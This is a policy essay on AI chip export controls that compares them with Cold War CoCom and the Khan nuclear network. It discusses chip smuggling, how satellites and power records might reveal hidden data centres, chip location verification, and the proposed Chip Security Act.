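Controls that begin with a short list tend to grow because civilian technology has military uses, governments add restrictions after each crisis, and politicians compete to look tough. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list means more licences to process and more companies with a reason to cheat. The chip controls have also grown, from direct sales to China in 2022 to rented computing power in 2026, though they can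 also loosen, as they did under the January 2026 rule.

The Soviet Union also got much of what CoCom was supposed to deny it. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Defense Department calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 in about a decade. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did, because managers had little reason to adopt new technology and factories struggled to copy what spies had stolen.

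Montgomery argued that Khan's customers had the hardware but lacked the skills to use it. China, by contrast, has the skills to use AI chips. Its companies lead the world in solar panels and batteries. Lind and Mastanduno argue that shortages have led Chinese companies to write more efficient AI software and improve their own chips, and suggest that controls may strengthen Chinese technology in the long run.

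The evidence that scarcity encouraged efficiency is mixed. The AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 needed far fewer chips than its American rivals, which supports the claim. But most notable Chinese models up to then had used foreign chips, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from ingenuity and how much from chips that were bought legally, stockpiled or smuggled. If smuggled chips supply about a third of China's computing power, some of China's apparent success in adapting to the controls may be due to failures in enforcing them.

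CoCom also caused quarrels among allies. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviets machine tools that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Toshiba had agreed only after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Khan's suppliers had used the same excuse, that somebody else would sell if they did not.

Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation on export controls to be harder now than it was under CoCom. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CoCom also had regular meetings and common lists, whereas the United States now negotiates with each government separately. The United States took much the same approach to Pakistan's inverter purchases in 1978, with uneven results.

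Still, CoCom may have been worth having. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. The Pentagon official who ran the export controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging his own work. A delay of that length would matter more for AI chips than it did for centrifuges, because chip technology changes much faster.

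### Are AI chips weapons?

AI chips have many uses, most of them commercial, whereas a centrifuge has one main use, enriching uranium for power stations or bombs. The appliance company behind the $120 million order presumably did not want a weapon. BIS partly accepts this objection, since its new rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

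Some buyers are closer to the military. Lind and Mastanduno cite a New York Times investigation that found more than a dozen state-affiliated organisations buying restricted chips. Some of these organisations were under sanctions for helping to modernise China's armed forces. The FBI says Lui sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government, but no court has yet tested this allegation. BIS argues that anyone with enough chips can train AI models useful for cyberattacks and weapons design, so a civilian buyer may also be a risk.

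These examples justify refusing particular buyers. The case for refusing commercial buyers is weaker, because it depends on what they or the Chinese state might later do with the chips. A government that doubts this argument may be slow to enforce American rules, and a company may feel little guilt about breaking them. Even in the nuclear trade, where the danger was much clearer, many suppliers found reasons to sell.

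The two trades also differ legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty barred Libya from seeking a bomb and required inspections of its nuclear material, but no comparable treaty limits China's computing power. Khan's customers had to hide their purchases at home as well as abroad, while selling restricted chips inside China is legal and resellers can advertise them. CNAS found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. This advertising makes the trade easier for outsiders to measure, but American investigators can expect little help from the Chinese police in stopping it.

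## Could a hidden stock of AI chips be found in time?

Investigators looking for a secret stock of AI chips have two tasks. The first, which export controls require today, is to notice when chips go missing between the factory and the approved customer. The second is to find data centres that their owners should have declared but did not. No treaty requires governments to declare data centres, so the second task would arise mainly under a future agreement to limit AI development.

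### Counting chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts with Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them (78 per cent) to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace much of this remainder and leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

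The figure of one million is a judgement, and it may be too low, because knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is. The buildings Epoch AI has located hold only about three million chips, or 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. A count by owner could also have counted every chip that the cloud company Megaspeed imported as Megaspeed's, including those that Nvidia could not find at Megaspeed's sites.

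The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could compare the factories' output with the chips they can find, much as the IAEA checks a country's uranium against its accounts. Nobody could have begun such a calculation for centrifuges, because their parts came from a great many firms. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

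That first search would be hard because millions of chips are already in use. The IAEA has a similar problem with Iran's centrifuges, which it can no longer account for.

### Power and heat

A large data centre is much easier to see than a centrifuge plant. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously, and nearly all of that power turns into heat, so the site needs cooling towers or large chillers. The building itself may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

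These figures work out at about 5,000 watts per square metre. Wood and colleagues gave about 160 for a centrifuge plant and 10,000 for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method that centrifuges replaced. A data centre's power density is therefore much closer to that of a gaseous diffusion plant. A centrifuge plant with the same floor area would draw about 0.3 megawatts, roughly as much as 320 H100s.

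Small data centres lose this visibility. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's figures for sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Doubtful |
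| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small units on a 12-metre container | No |

The limit of about 10 megawatts comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer, a researcher, wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than researchers who rely on public images. But someone searching a whole country would have to rule out every ordinary building that the program mistook for a data centre.

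Electricity records could narrow the search if power companies cooperated. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can use as much, however. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts.

### How large a project could stay hidden?

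Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, though nobody could rule one out with full confidence. By their ratio of power to chips, it would need about 100 megawatts. A single site holding a million missing chips would need about a gigawatt if each chip used as much power as an H100. Its power supply would probably reveal it long before it held that many, so the largest site that could stay hidden is much smaller than the number of missing chips suggests.

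But the chips need not be in one place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that advances in distributed training could let several data centres with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large training run together. Inspectors might then have to monitor quite small sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to relying on finding secret data centres. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s, far too small for a satellite to pick out.

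The search gets harder each year because newer chips fit the same computing power into a smaller building and better algorithms reduce how much a project needs.

Known smuggling deals are close to the limit of what satellites can detect. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Together they would draw roughly 8 megawatts if each used as much power as an H100. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would fill 66 sites of 10 megawatts each. Satellites could see sites of that size, but China also has many lawful data centres, and images of the roof cannot show whether the chips inside were licensed.

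### How much warning is enough?

Khan's customers took years to get their centrifuges running, so there was time to discover their programmes. A company can use AI chips as soon as it installs them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors announced charges about ten months after the servers allegedly reached China, and the buyers could have been using them in the meantime.

A ten-month delay in discovery would have mattered little in Libya, but it could be enough time to train an AI model on smuggled chips. Authorities who discover the smuggling late can still stop the next delivery, but they cannot take back a model the buyer has already trained.

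### What worked on Khan?

Informants, such as Urs Tinner in the Malaysian factory, did the most to expose Khan. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for AI as well. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that smaller sites employ fewer people who might talk, but the Malaysian factory had only about 30 permanent staff, and one well-placed informant was enough. The bigger problem in the Khan case was getting anyone to act. Frits Veerman lost his job after reporting his suspicions, so a whistleblower programme for AI would need to protect people like him and give them somewhere to report outside their own company.

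Sellers also noticed Pakistan's purchases early, but their suspicions in 1975 helped at most to get Khan moved to other work and did not stop the buying. Chip sellers have better records because they sell finished products they can count. Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed revealed a shortfall but could not show where the missing chips had gone. Visits can also mislead, as when inspectors in the Super Micro case allegedly saw replicas.

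Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse an export licence, but this is not known to have helped expose Khan. His partners made parts in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai, both outside the group. If the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a company a licence for an American chip, the company cannot ask another government to overrule the decision. But it could try another distributor under a different name, so it would help if sellers told one another which customers they had turned away.

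Officials who knew which ships to stop intercepted cargo on the BBC China and aluminium tubes bound for North Korea. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American officials have secretly put tracking devices in chip shipments they thought likely to be diverted. The devices could reveal a chain of middlemen that paperwork hides, but officials still need a reason to pick a particular shipment.

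Satellites reportedly followed the Malaysian containers to Dubai but were poor at finding enrichment plants. They should be much better at finding large data centres.

Particles of highly enriched uranium on Iran's equipment pointed inspectors to Pakistan years after the sale. Inspectors would lack this advantage with chips, because a chip removed before they arrive leaves no such trace.

### Checking where a chip is

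Unlike centrifuge parts, AI chips can help establish their own location. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that BIS cannot reliably tell where chips end up after export. Several researchers have proposed location checks to address this problem.

The leading method for locating a chip is to time its replies to signals from servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance, and replies to several servers narrow down its position. A slow reply proves less, since network traffic can also cause delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that software alone could do this at fairly low cost. It recommended combining the checks with a central register of chips.

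A register would record who owns each chip and where it should be. Without one, if a location check showed that a chip was in Malaysia, nobody could tell whether it was supposed to be there. The register would also have to track each chip through every resale. Khan's middlemen avoided this kind of tracking by repacking goods and changing the paperwork.

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compared methods on accuracy, security, repeatability and whether regulators could verify the results. It favours a central system of delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. One body would be responsible for knowing where every chip should be, and a third party certified by BIS would run the servers, so no company would have to report on its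 own customers.

CSET concludes that a system for verifying chips' locations would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites CSET. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to identify a building. Scher and Thiergart write that each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. Anyone who obtained the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else, so the system depends on how well chips resist tampering.

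On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites. The requirement applies to the right kind of customer, since Megaspeed was a cloud company. But Nvidia has given no starting date, and the software covers just over 100,000 chips so far, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

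### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress want to require such checks by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced a version the same month. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) described the bill as requiring chipmakers to build in technology that verifies location.

The later version of the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, is looser. As quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, but periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would qualify. The department could therefore comply without tracking any chip remotely. Press summaries that describe tracking as compulsory go further than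 this text, though negotiators may have changed it since.

Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, makes two sensible criticisms. Periodic audits may give a dishonest customer time to prepare, whereas nuclear inspectors can make some visits at short notice. She also thinks the one-year deadline is too long. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that could be in place in about a year, so the deadline looks achievable, but smugglers could move a great many chips before then.

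By 4 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. Its supporters were trying to add it, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions of that bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text.

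Reports differ on how settled the matter is. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as saying that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. If so, the Act will probably be in the final bill. The Trump administration's position is less clear. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), but he was talking about limits on sales.

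### Cost, privacy and trust

The chip industry's main objection has been that the checks may not work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that "of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. It is still unclear whether they would work on millions of chips whose owners may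 want to defeat them.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Honest buyers would also lose time. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, complained that BIS's November licence rule added "an entirely new layer of compliance" for firms that had already passed background checks. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that he feared the rule was "vilifying an entire region", but would gladly adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped his customers get approval. This supports the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's argument that without location checks, BIS has to choose between restricting whole countries and letting more chips disappear.

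The privacy objection is easier to meet than the others. A location check accurate to 20 miles reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what its owner is computing. Trust is harder to secure, because foreign customers must also believe that American officials will never ask for more. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), asks whether buyers would keep trusting American technology with such controls built in. Beijing has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an obvious interest in opposing them, but other governments could share the worry. If enough of them bought Chinese chips instead, the United States could no longer track the chips they used.

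Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks can therefore show that a chip has been smuggled, but they cannot detect a forbidden customer who rents it. To detect such customers, BIS depends on data centres to identify them truthfully, much as earlier officials depended on end-user certificates.
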